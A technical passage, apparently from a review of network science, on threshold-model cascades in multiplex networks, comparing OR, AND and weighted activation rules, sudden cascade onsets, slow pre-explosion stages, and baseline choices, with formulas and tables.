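Large cascades usually appear gradually as the mean degree increases from zero, but Lee, Brummitt and Goh found that they appear suddenly when there are few OR nodes. At R = 0.18, the onset changed from gradual to sudden when the share of OR nodes fell below about 28%, at z = 1.36. They simulated networks of a million nodes with OR shares of 20%, 50% and 100%, averaging over 100 runs, and the onset was sudden only at 20%.

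AND nodes make a cascade harder to start but easier to continue. While few nodes are active, hardly any AND nodes have active neighbours in both layers, so the cascade spreads mainly through OR nodes and can stop while few nodes are active. Once many nodes are active, AND nodes start to reach their thresholds in both layers, and each one that activates helps others do the same. The same network can therefore have a low and a high level of activity at which a cascade would stop, with a tipping level in between.

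A cascade from a small seed stops at the low level if there is one. Adding links raises the low level and lowers the tipping level until the two meet and disappear, and the cascade then climbs to the high level. With more OR nodes, there is only one resting level, which rises smoothly with the mean degree. The boundary between the two cases, where all three levels merge into one, is called a cusp.

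These levels are the fixed points of the recursion, the values of q that it leaves unchanged. With 20% OR nodes at z = 2.13, it reads, to second order,

$$q\approx\rho_0+0.92\,q+1.63\,q^2$$

The positive q² term comes mostly from AND nodes with one active neighbour in each layer. A low resting level exists only if ρ<sub>0</sub> is below 0.078²/(4 × 1.63), or about 0.00094. Lee, Brummitt and Goh used a seed fraction of 0.001 and saw the jump at z ≈ 2.13, so the approximation is close. In the full recursion, the final active share jumps at that z from about 3% of the network to nearly 90%.

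This jump depends on the seed fraction. With 20% OR nodes, λ peaks at 0.957, near z = 2.85, so each early activation causes fewer than one more at every mean degree. A cascade then needs at least about one seed per 5,000 nodes, even at the most favorable mean degree. With one seed per 1,000 nodes, large cascades are possible from z = 2.13 to about 4. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal define the onset by infinitesimal seeds, and by that standard this network has no global cascades.

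The eigenvalue λ first reaches 1 at an OR share of about 21%. The position of the cusp also depends on the seed. For a vanishingly small seed, the onset is sudden if the q² term is positive when λ reaches 1, and gradual if it is negative. At R = 0.18, this term changes sign at about 32% OR nodes and z = 1.22. Vanishingly small seeds therefore produce no global cascades below 21% OR nodes, a sudden onset between 21% and 32%, and a gradual onset above 32%.

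Sudden onsets also occur with one layer. *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* had already found them where thresholds differ between nodes, and Dodds (2010) reproduces the calculation in a course assignment for *Complex Networks, CSYS/MATH 303*. With normally distributed thresholds and a standard deviation of 0.2, the onset becomes sudden once the mean threshold passes 0.354. In both this model and the OR–AND mixture, some nodes are easy to activate, and the much harder ones activate only after them. However, Lee, Brummitt and Goh note that the two models have quite different cascade regions, and they tried and failed to imitate the mixture on a single layer by adjusting thresholds.

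### Cascades that stall before they spread

Cascades just past the sudden onset are also slow. Lee, Brummitt and Goh followed one on a network of a million nodes with 20% OR nodes and z = 2.3, and divided it into four stages. At first, activation grew exponentially, and more OR nodes than AND nodes activated even though AND nodes were four times as numerous. Growth then slowed for both kinds. In the third stage it sped up again, and active AND nodes outnumbered active OR nodes. Finally, the cascade ran out of nodes to activate.

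The slow second stage occurs as q passes the old position of the low resting level, which has just disappeared at z = 2.3. At its slowest, q rises by only about 0.0004 per round, when roughly 2% of the network is active.

Lee, Brummitt and Goh call this stage a "crucial window of opportunity for intervention" for anyone trying to prevent large cascades, such as a bank regulator. The recursion partly supports this, because a small change would be enough. At z = 2.3, moving one node in a hundred from the OR rule to the AND rule would bring back the low resting level, and a cascade still in its slow stage would stop there.

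Recognising the slow stage is harder. With z = 2.0 and the same seed fraction, the cascade stops for good at just under 2% of the network. With z = 2.3, it lingers near 2% and then spreads to about 92%. A regulator who saw only the number of failed banks could not tell these cases apart. They would need to know how dense the layers are and how many banks follow each rule, or intervene in many cascades that would have stopped on their own.

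Lee, Choi and colleagues (2016) examined why many kinds of cascade stall and then explode in *Universal mechanism for hybrid percolation transitions*. In the slow stage, each activation causes about one more on average, so the cascade neither grows much nor dies. Meanwhile, the number of nodes that need just one more active neighbour to activate increases. Eventually the cascade starts reaching these nodes, and each activation then causes more than one other. They found the same pattern in Watts's model on a single layer, with R = 0.16 and z = 7.48, so it does not require several layers.

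At the exact transition, a cascade started by one node stays in its slow stage for a number of steps proportional to N<sup>1/3</sup>, where N is the number of nodes. Lee, Choi and colleagues call this stage the "golden time" for action. It would last only ten times as long in a network a thousand times larger. Lee, Brummitt and Goh instead simulated cascades started by a fixed fraction of the network. In a large network, the delay then depends mainly on how far the mean degree is past the jump, and is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that distance.

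A cascade's slow stage does not always end in collapse. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of networks in which each node fails if its partner in the other network does. At the critical point, the chance of collapse depended on n<sub>0</sub>³/N, where n<sub>0</sub> is the number of initial failures and N is the network size. A network 1,000 times larger therefore faces the same risk from only ten times as many initial failures, a much smaller share of its nodes.

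Laboratory experiments provide evidence for such delays in physical systems. Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, built two superconducting networks separated by a layer that blocks current but conducts heat. When a segment in one network changed state, it altered the temperature, which could trigger a change in the other network. Close to the critical current, the resistance stayed almost level for thousands of seconds before dropping abruptly to zero. The delay grew with the cube root of the system's size and shrank with the square root of the distance from the critical current. During the plateau, each change triggered about one other.

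In simulations on a square grid, *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) found that the slow stage lasted longer when the links between layers reached further. The laboratory result makes the stall-and-explode mechanism physically credible, but it is not evidence that banks or people follow the AND rule. A regulator would also need to know how much real time one step of the model represents.

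### The cost of blocking

A rule that blocks harmful cascades also blocks useful ones. If a new safety practice could spread through friendships alone, in a layer with z = 3.5 and R = 0.18, a handful of early adopters might be enough to start a cascade. If everyone also waited for a similar share of their colleagues to adopt it, nearly one person in twenty would have to adopt the practice without encouragement before it spread widely.

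Zhong, Srivastava and Leonard (2020) studied this trade-off in *Influence Spread in the Heterogeneous Multiplex Linear Threshold Model*. In one of their examples, a person deciding whether to wear a face mask may respond to what neighbours do, to what people on social media report doing, or only to both together. In their model, each agent draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each layer.

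The simplest case is a line of agents who can both see and hear the agents next to them. If one neighbour is active, the next agent activates with probability 0.75 under the OR rule, 0.5 with a single layer, and 0.25 under the AND rule. The chance that activity travels five steps is 24%, 3% and 0.1% respectively. The results differ even though the layers have identical links, because each layer has its own threshold.

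Zhong and colleagues then asked which mix of rules works best for a group of six agents, one of whom senses an outside signal. They counted the signal as real if it appeared in both layers and as spurious if it appeared in only one. They scored all 64 ways of assigning the two rules by taking the average number of agents that responded to real signals and subtracting c times the average number that responded to spurious ones. When c was close to zero, the best group used only OR, and from about c = 3 it used only AND. In between, the best group was mixed, with more AND agents as c rose. The best choice also depended on where in the network the AND agents were.

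The test favours the AND rule because it defines a spurious signal as one that an agent senses in only one layer. An AND agent cannot respond to such a signal, so it cannot start a false alarm. Outside the model, a true warning may also reach a group through a single channel first. A depositor might hear from a well-informed colleague that a bank is insolvent long before any friend has heard of it. The AND rule would suppress that warning as well as a false rumour.

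## The case that it depends on how much each link type counts

Under both the OR rule and the AND rule, a node checks its threshold in each layer separately, and all layers count equally. But people often combine influence from different groups and give some groups more weight than others. *Analysis of complex contagions in random multiplex networks* (Yağan and Gligor, 2012) proposed the weighted rule for such cases. Under this rule, a node compares its weighted share of active neighbours with a single threshold. The weights depend on what is spreading, so classmates may count more than relatives for a video game and less for a cleaning product.

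### The weighted rule

Suppose there are r types of link, and a node has k<sub>i</sub> neighbours of type i, of whom m<sub>i</sub> are active. Each type has a weight c<sub>i</sub> for the content in question. The node activates when

$$\frac{c_1m_1+c_2m_2+\dots+c_rm_r}{c_1k_1+c_2k_2+\dots+c_rk_r}\ge R$$

Yağan and Gligor call the left-hand side the perceived proportion of active neighbours. They credit the idea to Granovetter, who suggested that a friend might count twice as much as a stranger. If three of a person's four friends and four of the sixteen strangers nearby are active, the plain proportion is 7/20, or 35%. Counting friends twice raises it to 10/24, or about 42%.

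Multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, so with two types of link only the ratio c = c<sub>1</sub>/c<sub>2</sub> matters. Equal weights (c = 1) give Watts's ordinary rule on the merged links. A weight of zero removes a layer, because its links then count neither for nor against activation.

A link type with a very small weight, unlike one with zero weight, can still influence people who have no other type of link, even if it barely affects most people. When all of a person's links are of one type, the weight cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the person responds to those neighbours as if the links were unweighted.

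The perceived proportion is an average of the active shares in the separate layers:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,\frac{m_i}{k_i},\qquad \omega_i=\frac{c_ik_i}{\sum_j c_jk_j}$$

The factors ω<sub>i</sub> add up to 1, so the result lies between the smallest and largest layer shares. These factors depend on how many neighbours the node has in each layer. If all links have equal weight, a person's twenty colleagues account for 83% of the total weight and their four friends for the rest. Each friend would have to count five times as much as a colleague for the two groups to have equal influence.

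No choice of weights turns the weighted rule into the OR rule, which always uses the largest share. Take a node with four neighbours in each layer and R = 0.18. Under the OR rule, one active neighbour in either layer is enough to activate it. Under the weighted rule, one active neighbour in layer 1 is enough only if c is at least 2.57, and one in layer 2 is enough only if c is at most 0.39, so no value of c satisfies both conditions. The weights can't reproduce the AND rule either, for a similar reason, and *Reentrant phase transitions in threshold driven contagion on multiplex networks* (2019) accordingly lists all three as separate versions of the threshold model.

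Morris's limit of one half, which does not hold under the OR rule, holds again under the weighted rule. On a single network, it is proved by counting the links between active and inactive nodes. Here one can add up the weights of those links instead. A link has the same weight at both ends, so if R is above one half, every activation lowers the total, and a cascade from a few seeds must stop.

A weight applies equally to active and inactive neighbours, so if an online contact's activity counts a quarter as much as a colleague's, so does their inactivity. This assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because people online often see who has adopted something but never notice who has not. In that case the inactive contacts should drop out of the denominator, and the rule would behave more like the OR rule.

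### One-way links between vulnerable nodes

In Watts's model, if two neighbours are both vulnerable, either can activate the other, so any member of a connected cluster of vulnerable nodes can activate the whole cluster. If link types have unequal weights, some members may be unable to do so.

Suppose online links count a quarter as much as physical ones (c = 0.25), and the threshold R is 0.18. Ana has four online contacts and no physical ones. Ben has four online contacts and two physical ones. Ana and Ben are joined by an online link, and activation can spread along it from Ben to Ana but not from Ana to Ben. If Ben activates first, Ana's perceived proportion is 0.25, so she activates too. If Ana activates first, Ben's is only 0.25/(4 × 0.25 + 2), or 0.08, so he does not. Ben is still vulnerable, because a single active physical contact would raise his perceived proportion to 1/3.

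The vulnerable nodes thus form a directed network, and the single vulnerable cluster splits into several groups. The giant in-component contains the nodes from which activation can spread to a large part of the network. The giant out-component contains the nodes that activation can reach from a large part of the network. Where the two overlap, every node can eventually activate every other. Yağan and Gligor define this overlap as the vulnerable cluster.

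A global cascade needs only the giant in-component, which could in principle exist without any overlap. In a long one-way chain, for instance, an early member can activate all later members, but no member can activate an earlier one. Global cascades could therefore occur in a network with no vulnerable cluster. In Yağan and Gligor's simulations, the vulnerable cluster and global cascades always appeared over the same range of mean degrees, so this did not happen on their random networks.

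They present this as a difference from earlier models, but the OR rule also produces one-way links. A person with eight colleagues and three friends is vulnerable only through friends. That person can activate a colleague who has few colleagues, but that colleague alone cannot activate them.

### The cascade condition and the chance of starting one

The cascade condition again takes the form of a 2 by 2 matrix. Let v<sub>1</sub> be 1 for a node that a single active type-1 neighbour can activate, and 0 otherwise, and define v<sub>2</sub> in the same way. With angle brackets for averages over all nodes, the matrix is

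$$J=\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{\langle k_1(k_1-1)\,v_1\rangle}{\langle k_1\rangle}&\dfrac{\langle k_1k_2\,v_1\rangle}{\langle k_1\rangle}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\langle k_1k_2\,v_2\rangle}{\langle k_2\rangle}&\dfrac{\langle k_2(k_2-1)\,v_2\rangle}{\langle k_2\rangle}\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes a node reached by a type-1 link from a neighbor that has just activated. The node activates only if v<sub>1</sub> = 1, and it then has k<sub>1</sub> − 1 other type-1 links and k<sub>2</sub> type-2 links along which activation can spread. The row's two entries are the averages of these numbers, counted as zero when the node does not activate. As before, global cascades are possible when the leading eigenvalue λ exceeds 1.

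The matrix is similar to the one for the OR rule, but v<sub>1</sub> now depends on both degrees. A node is vulnerable through type 1 only if c<sub>1</sub>/(c<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>k<sub>2</sub>) is at least R, so every extra link of type 2 makes it harder to activate through type 1. Under the weighted rule, λ can be smaller than its value for at least one layer alone, which never happens under the OR rule.

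The eigenvalue settles whether a global cascade can happen, not how often one does. For that, let u<sub>1</sub> be the probability that following a type-1 link out of an active node leads to only a finite number of further activations. Either the node at the far end does not activate, or it does and all of its other links lead to finite chains:

$$u_1=1-\frac{\big\langle k_1v_1\,(1-u_1^{\,k_1-1}u_2^{\,k_2})\big\rangle}{\langle k_1\rangle}$$

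Swapping the types gives the equation for u<sub>2</sub>. A randomly chosen first node fails to set off a global cascade only if every one of its links leads to a finite chain, so the trigger probability is

$$P=1-\big\langle u_1^{\,k_1}u_2^{\,k_2}\big\rangle$$

This formula does not require the first node to be vulnerable, because the experimenter switches it on regardless.

The two-layer tree recursion gives the size of a cascade, now using the weighted rule to determine which nodes activate. It also counts the stable nodes that activate late. For very small q, the recursion gives the matrix above with v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> exchanged in the off-diagonal entries. The product of these entries stays the same, and so does λ. The two calculations therefore agree on where global cascades begin, but they can differ greatly on how often cascades happen and how far they reach.

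### Experiments with half the population online

Yağan and Gligor tested the theory on networks of 500,000 nodes with R = 0.18. Every node belonged to a physical layer, which represents mutual contacts such as conversations and phone calls, and had a 50% chance of also belonging to an online layer. Both layers were random, with the same mean degree z among their members. They started each run by activating one random node, and used 5,000 runs to estimate the trigger probability and 100 to estimate the final size.

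When online links counted a quarter as much as physical ones, they found global cascades at mean degrees from 1.0 to 4.9. When the two types counted equally, the range was 0.7 to 3.9. Solving the matrix condition more finely puts the lower edges slightly further down, and gives a comparison with the physical layer alone:

| Weight of an online link (physical = 1) | Cascade window |
|---|---|
| No online layer | 1.02 to 5.76 |
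| 0.25 | 0.91 to 4.92 |
| 1 | 0.60 to 3.90 |
| 4 | 0.85 to 4.15 |

At each of these weights, the online layer moves the window towards lower densities and narrows it. Adding equally weighted online links makes global cascades possible when people have 0.8 contacts per layer on average, but prevents them when people have 5. The OR rule would have made cascades easier in both cases.

When both kinds of content can spread, they also differ in how often they cause cascades. At z = 3, one random node set off a global cascade with probability 0.84 when online links counted a quarter as much, and 0.65 when they counted equally. The eigenvalue is also higher in the first case, at 1.74 compared with 1.32. According to the recursion, a cascade that takes hold reaches about 97% of the population in either case, so a record of only the large cascades would show no difference between the two kinds of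 content.

The probabilities u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> show where the failures come from. At z = 3, a physical link out of an active node starts an endless chain about 28% of the time and an online link about 15%, even though the two have equal weight. An online link always leads to someone who belongs to both layers, and such people tend to have more neighbours in total and are harder to tip.

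The simulations matched the theory closely except near the upper edge. Yağan and Gligor attribute that gap to the finite size of the networks. When they varied the threshold R, global cascades did not occur above R = 0.25, the limit for a single Poisson layer, at any of the weights they plotted (0.1, 1 and 4). At a weight of 4, the limit fell to 0.23.

### Two opposite patterns

In a second set of experiments, Yağan and Gligor kept the network fixed and varied only c, the weight of an online link relative to a physical one. They found that moderate weights could either prevent cascades or be the only weights that allowed cascades, depending on how dense the layers were.

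With a mean degree of 1.5 online and 5.5 in the physical layer, global cascades occurred when c was at most 0.27 or at least 3.22, and at no value in between. With a mean degree of 0.7 in both layers, they occurred only when c was between about 0.5 and 2.5. The matrix gives these eigenvalues:

| Weight c of an online link | λ, degrees 1.5 online and 5.5 physical | λ, degrees 0.7 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
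| Close to 0 | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Very large | 1.40 | 0.70 |

In the first network, each layer can carry a global cascade alone, but the physical layer barely can. It lies near the upper edge of its cascade window, so a little extra inactivity around each node can stop the spread. Online links with a small weight add almost none. At intermediate weights, inactive online contacts make people harder to activate through physical links, and active ones count too little to compensate. At large weights, the cascade spreads through the sparse online layer, and physical contacts no longer hold people back much.

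The boundary at 0.27 depends on people with five physical contacts and two online ones. A single active physical contact gives them a perceived proportion of 1/(5 + 2c), which drops below 0.18 when c passes 0.278. At that point λ falls from about 1.05 to 0.97. The upper boundary similarly depends on people with five physical contacts and four online ones, whom a single active online contact can activate only when c is at least 3.214. When everyone has the same threshold, a tiny change in a weight can therefore switch global cascades on or off. If thresholds varied from person to person, λ would change more smoothly with c.

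In the second network, neither layer has enough links to carry a cascade alone, so a cascade has to use both. When c is close to zero, an online contact can activate only people who have no physical contacts, and those people have no physical links through which to pass the change on. When c is very large, the same happens with the layers reversed. Activation can keep crossing between the layers only when both types of link have appreciable weight.

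In *Clustering determines the dynamics of complex contagions in multiplex networks*, Zhuang, Arenas and Yağan (2016) also found cascades only at moderate weights when layers were sparse and had many closed triangles of contacts. When one layer is much denser than the other, cascades can instead be limited to low weights or to high ones. With mean degrees of 6.0 online and 1.5 physical, Yağan and Gligor found cascades only when c was 0.5 or less.

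### More, less or equally vulnerable

From these results, Yağan and Gligor conclude that a multiplex network can be more, less or equally vulnerable to cascades than a single network with the same total degrees. All three cases occur in their experiments. At z = 4 and R = 0.18, equal weights allow no global cascade, but a weight of 4 on online links does. At z = 0.7, equal weights allow global cascades, but a weight of 0.25 does not. The multiplex and single networks are equally vulnerable when c = 1, at least where merging the layers does not change which kinds of people are linked to one another.

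This directly challenges the claim by Brummitt and colleagues that multiplex networks are generically more vulnerable, but it does not refute it. Their result is correct for the OR rule, which is not a special case of the weighted rule. The disagreement is over which rule describes people and, for the weighted rule, what the weights should be. *Multi-Stage Complex Contagions in Random Multiplex Networks* (2018) extends the weighted rule to nodes with more than two states, but it also takes the weights as inputs.

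### Measuring the weights

Yağan and Gligor chose their weights for illustration. To use the rule for prediction, someone would have to measure the weights for each kind of content.

Field evidence supports the idea that link types differ. Shi, Airoldi and Christakis (2025), in *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks*, mapped 11 types of relationship in 110 Honduran villages before a 22-month programme of health counselling for randomly chosen households. For each type, they measured how many pairs of villagers would be further apart, or cut off, without it. They then estimated how much lower the level of correct health knowledge would have been without the paths that type made possible.

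Health-advice ties and ties between people who spent free time together did about equally well on the first measure. On the second, removing the health-advice ties lowered correct knowledge considerably, while removing the free-time ties made almost no difference. Network position therefore does not explain the gap, but a plausible reason is what people usually exchange through each type of tie. The effects were small, however. Even closest-friend ties, the most important type, accounted for at most 1.16 percentage points, or about 179 of 15,398 people. The ties were also removed statistically, not in real life, and only health knowledge spread through them. Showing that weights change with content would also require finding something that spreads better through free-time ties than through health-advice ties.

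Chandrasekhar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplexing in Networks and Diffusion*, used an experiment in 68 Indian villages. In each village, the experimenters told three or five randomly chosen people about a promotion with prizes, then counted the calls from villagers who wanted to register. Villages averaged 8.7 calls. They had about 6.4 more calls when the people first told were one standard deviation more central in the advice network. The difference was 5.5 calls for the network of borrowing and lending rice or kerosene, 4.3 for socialising, and 1.2 for shared subcaste.

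Combining the layers predicted calls better than using advice alone, treating people as linked if they shared any tie, or treating them as linked only if they shared every tie. This result fits a rule in which each layer has its own weight, but it does not test that rule, because news of a prize can spread through a single conversation, with no threshold to pass. The estimates for advice, borrowing and socialising are also too imprecise to rank with confidence.

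Comparing several topics on the same links gives better evidence that influence varies with content. *Real-time Topic-aware Influence Maximization Using Preprocessing* (Chen, Lin and Yang, 2014) examined estimates of influence on Flixster, a film-rating site, and in a network of computer scientists who had co-written papers. Of 425,228 links between Flixster users, about 35,000 carried some influence for one topic and about 232,000 for another. Of 34,334 links between scientists, the number that carried some influence ranged from 1,236 to 13,331, depending on the topic. Hardly any links between scientists were strong for two topics, whereas film topics shared many strong links.

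These figures are probabilities that one person influences another, not weights in a threshold rule. The film estimates come from friends who rated the same film shortly after one another, which may reflect shared taste rather than influence. The figures also vary from link to link within a topic. Yağan and Gligor give every link of a type the same weight for everyone, so even a well-measured c would average over relationships that differ greatly.

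The precision a forecast needs depends on the network. In the example with mean degrees of 1.5 and 5.5, global cascades are possible at a weight of 0.25 but not at 0.30. In the Indian villages, the standard error of the estimate for the advice layer was more than a third of the estimate.

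## Comparing a layered network with a single merged one

Whether an extra layer makes cascades easier depends partly on what the layered network is compared with. If the layer adds links, as when someone takes a second job and gains new colleagues, the natural comparison is with the network before those links were added. The unsorted network is the natural baseline when a researcher only separates existing contacts into friends and colleagues. Brummitt and colleagues call the first change combining and the second splitting, and report that both make cascades easier. Yağan and Gligor make only the second comparison, since their baseline is a single network with the same total degrees.

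If each of two layers has mean degree z, the baseline is a network of mean degree z when we add a second layer to it, but one of mean degree 2z when we sort its edges into two layers. At a threshold of R = 0.18, a single random network can carry global cascades with mean degree 4 but not with mean degree 8, so the choice of baseline can change the conclusion about how layering affects cascades.

### Two equal layers under each rule

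The table covers two independent layers with Poisson degrees, R = 0.18 and a vanishingly small seed. Mean degrees are per layer, so the merged network has twice the mean degree shown. The last four columns give λ, the number of further activations per activation.

| Network and rule | Cascade window | z = 0.8 | z = 2 | z = 4 | z = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 1.02 to 5.76 | 0.79 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
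| Both layers merged | 0.51 to 2.88 | 1.47 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Weighted rule, equal weights | 0.51 to 2.88 | 1.47 | 1.73 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| OR rule | 0.50 to 8.26 | 1.59 | 3.61 | 4.25 | 1.78 |
| AND rule | none | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |

When nodes add up their neighbours over both layers, adding a second layer halves the layer density at both ends of the cascade window. Cascades can therefore spread through sparser layers, but nodes also become hard to activate at a lower density. The OR rule widens the window at both ends.

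The lower edge of the cascade window is nearly the same under the OR rule (0.50) and in the merged network (0.51), because only a lack of links limits cascades there. The upper edge is 8.26 under the OR rule but 2.88 in the merged network. The gain that Brummitt and colleagues found from combining layers therefore comes both from new links, which extend the window downwards, and from separate thresholds, which extend it upwards. At z = 4, adding the links without sorting them into layers lowers λ from 1.73 to 0.34, and sorting them under the OR rule then raises it to 4.25.

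The two comparisons agree when all nodes follow the OR rule or all follow the AND rule, but they can disagree in mixed populations. With 30% OR nodes and 70% AND nodes at z = 4, λ is 1.30, which is lower than for one layer alone (1.73) but much higher than for the merged network (0.34). Adding the second layer therefore makes cascades harder here, while sorting the merged network's links into layers makes them easier.

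The table assumes that a node's degrees in the two layers are unrelated and that a node that activates is active in both. Merging the layers can cause further errors when degrees are correlated, or when firms fail in one market but survive in another.

### The effect of a fixed threshold

Sorting a person's contacts into layers cannot change how that person behaves, but it can change what a threshold model predicts. Suppose a woman has eight contacts and takes up a habit once two of them have. In the merged network, a threshold of R = 0.18 fits this behavior, since 1/8 is below it and 2/8 is above it. If a researcher then splits the contacts into four friends and four colleagues and applies the OR rule with the same R to each group, the model predicts that she will act after only one contact has, since 1/4 is above the threshold. The prediction changes because the researcher kept the fraction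 fixed while dividing the group it refers to.

This happens throughout the network. At z = 4, the share of nodes that a single active neighbour can activate is 19% in the merged network, while under the OR rule 95% of nodes are vulnerable through at least one layer.

We can see how much of the OR effect comes from this by keeping the number of active neighbours each node needs in the merged network, but requiring them all to be in the same layer. A node is then vulnerable only if it has at most five neighbours in total, as in the merged network, and the window shrinks back to 0.51 to 2.88. Larger seeds are now less effective than in the merged network, because active neighbours in different layers no longer count together.

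Conversely, if the layers stay merged but every node's threshold is halved to 0.09, the window runs from 0.50 to 7.56, close to the OR window. For two equal layers, most of the gain from sorting under the OR rule therefore comes from a lower threshold.

With a fixed threshold, the result also depends on how finely the researcher sorts the links. Take a network with a total mean degree of 8 and divide its links at random into equal layers:

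| Number of layers | λ under the OR rule, R = 0.18 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 7.40 |
| 8 | 7.96 |

With very many layers, each link is the only one in its layer for the two people it joins. One active neighbour is then enough to activate a person, whatever the threshold, and λ approaches 8. A researcher who kept subdividing layers, for example by splitting colleagues by floor and then by desk, could make almost any connected network look prone to global cascades.

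Brummitt and colleagues have a reasonable reply, since they describe splitting as discovering that a network contains several channels whose influences do not simply add up. On this view the merged model was wrong from the start, and the threshold of 0.18 describes how people react within each setting. The comparison is then fair if someone measured the threshold separately in each setting, but not if they derived it from people's responses to all their contacts together.

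For new links, a fixed threshold is easier to defend, because a person's response to colleagues may well stay the same after joining a sports club. If the extra layer does make people more demanding within each setting, the OR window narrows in steps:

| Threshold within each layer | OR window |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.50 to 8.26 |
| 0.22 | 0.50 to 6.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.53 to 4.61 |
| 0.36 | 0.79 to 2.27 |

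The upper edge of the OR window stays above that of one layer with R = 0.18 until the new threshold passes one quarter, and above that of the merged network until it passes one third. At 0.36, twice the original threshold, the OR window lies entirely inside the merged network's window. The claim that layers help therefore holds when thresholds rise moderately, but not when they double.

### Layers that differ while the average stays the same

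Kobayashi and Onaga (2021), in *Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks*, avoid much of this problem by keeping the average strength of influence constant. They derive the threshold *R* from a game in which an active player gains *a* from each active neighbour and loses *c* for each inactive one. Being active gives a net gain once the active share of neighbours exceeds *R* = *c*/(*a* + *c*). With two layers, players add up their gains and losses across both. If *a* and *c* are the same in both layers, the game is identical to one on the merged network.

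They then set the gain to (1 − δ)a in one layer and (1 + δ)a in the other, and leave c unchanged. Dividing through by a + c turns their condition into

$$\frac{[1-\delta(1-R)]\,m_1+[1+\delta(1-R)]\,m_2}{k_1+k_2}>R$$

Active neighbours in the two layers now have different weights, but the weights always average 1. Inactive neighbours count equally in both layers, unlike under Yağan and Gligor's rule.

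Kobayashi and Onaga found that such differences between layers enlarge the region in which global cascades occur. In their explanation, the layer with the looser condition leads the cascade and the other follows. For two equal layers and a vanishingly small seed at R = 0.18, their condition gives:

| Difference between layers (δ) | Cascade window |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 to 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 to 3.62 |
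| 1 | 1.00 to 5.89 |

The cascade window widens at the dense end. A node with seven neighbours in total needs two active ones when the layers are alike, but at δ = 0.5 one active neighbour in the stronger layer is enough. The window shrinks at the sparse end because links in the weaker layer activate fewer nodes. A difference between layers can therefore make cascades easier in dense networks without lowering the average requirement, though the effect is much smaller than under the OR rule with a fixed threshold.

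### Imitating the layers with a single network

If a merged network with suitably adjusted thresholds behaved like the layered one, researchers could ignore the layers and fit the thresholds. Lee, Brummitt and Goh tested this on their mixture of OR and AND nodes. They built a single network with mean degree 2z and gave the nodes standing in for OR nodes a threshold of R/2 and the rest a threshold of R. They halved the threshold because a given number of active neighbours is about half as large a share of a node's neighbours across two layers as in one.

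With 20% OR nodes, the layered network and the single merged one differ in the boundaries of the cascade region and in where cascades appear suddenly rather than gradually. The difference is large at R = 0.18. For vanishingly small seeds, the single network has cascades from z = 0.51 to 5.00, measured per original layer, and they appear gradually at the lower end of this range. The layered network has no cascades at any z for such seeds, and with larger seeds its cascades appear suddenly.

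The merged network fails to imitate the layered one mainly because of the AND nodes. Halving the threshold works fairly well when all nodes follow the OR rule, as the window of 0.50 to 7.56 showed. But an AND node with two neighbours in each layer activates only if it has an active neighbour in each. The corresponding node in the merged network has four neighbours and a threshold of 0.18, so a single active neighbour can activate it.

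Raising the merged network's threshold would not fully solve this. An AND node with four neighbours in each layer activates if one neighbour in each layer is active, but not if two are active in one layer and none in the other. The node has two active neighbours in the merged network in both cases, so no threshold can separate them. OR nodes have the same problem when one active friend is enough to activate them but one active colleague is not. Lee, Brummitt and Goh tried only one set of thresholds. Another set might fit the cascade sizes better, but none can reproduce every node's response.

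A single network can reproduce the layers exactly if it has extra nodes. In *Least Cost Influence Maximization Across Multiple Social Networks*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) wanted to find the smallest group of seed users who could influence a given share of people across several online networks. Their model uses the OR rule. To apply existing single-network algorithms, they represent each user by a central node and one node per layer. Each layer node has its layer's threshold and receives influence from other users' central nodes. As soon as one layer node activates, it activates the user's central node, which then influences other users in every layer.

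This reproduces each step of the layered cascade in two steps. With two layers, the network needs three nodes per user. The extra nodes record which layer each influence came from, information that merging discards. Zhang and colleagues also offer a more compact version, which saves computing time but can miss activations, so it gives only a lower bound on the spread.

### Why layers were found both to speed and to slow cascades

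Li, Yan and Jiang (2015), in *Cross-layers cascade in multiplex networks*, tried to reconcile several models in which layers speed up cascades with studies of real communication that had found information travelling along needlessly long routes. Part of their answer concerns the baseline. In the conference version, *Cross-Layers Cascade in Multiplex Networks*, Li and Jiang note that two of the studies reporting a speed-up had compared connected layers with separate ones, not with the merged network.

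Their model gives each agent a copy in every layer and describes the connection between layers partly through a mapping of which copies depend on one another. The mapping can be one-way, pair each copy with exactly one partner in both directions, or link several nodes to several others, as when one power station supplies many communication nodes. Li and colleagues study the two-way, one-to-one case, in which an agent who activates in one layer is immediately active in all of them.

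The other part is a transfer coefficient, which sets how much influence an active agent carries into a given layer. An agent activates when the number of its active neighbours in any one layer, multiplied by that layer's coefficient, reaches its threshold. The threshold is therefore a count rather than a share of contacts. Li and colleagues argue that people can more easily judge how much influence they have received than what fraction of all their contacts it represents.

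Li and colleagues illustrate the slowing effect with four agents who are all linked to one another. Agent 1 is the seed, agent 2 needs one active neighbour, and agents 3 and 4 each need two. In the merged network, agent 2 activates in the first round and agents 3 and 4 in the second. In the layered network, agent 3's link to agent 1 is in one layer and its link to agent 2 is in the other. Agent 3 doesn't have two active neighbours in either layer until agent 4 activates, so it activates in the third round.

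Three variations change the result:

- **Repeated links.** A third layer that contains both of agent 3's missing contacts brings the time back to two rounds.
- **Stronger influence.** Doubling the coefficient in the first layer lets agent 1 activate everyone in one round, faster than in the merged network.
- **Negative influence.** If agent 4 discourages its neighbours in the second layer, it cancels out agent 2's influence and agent 3 never activates.

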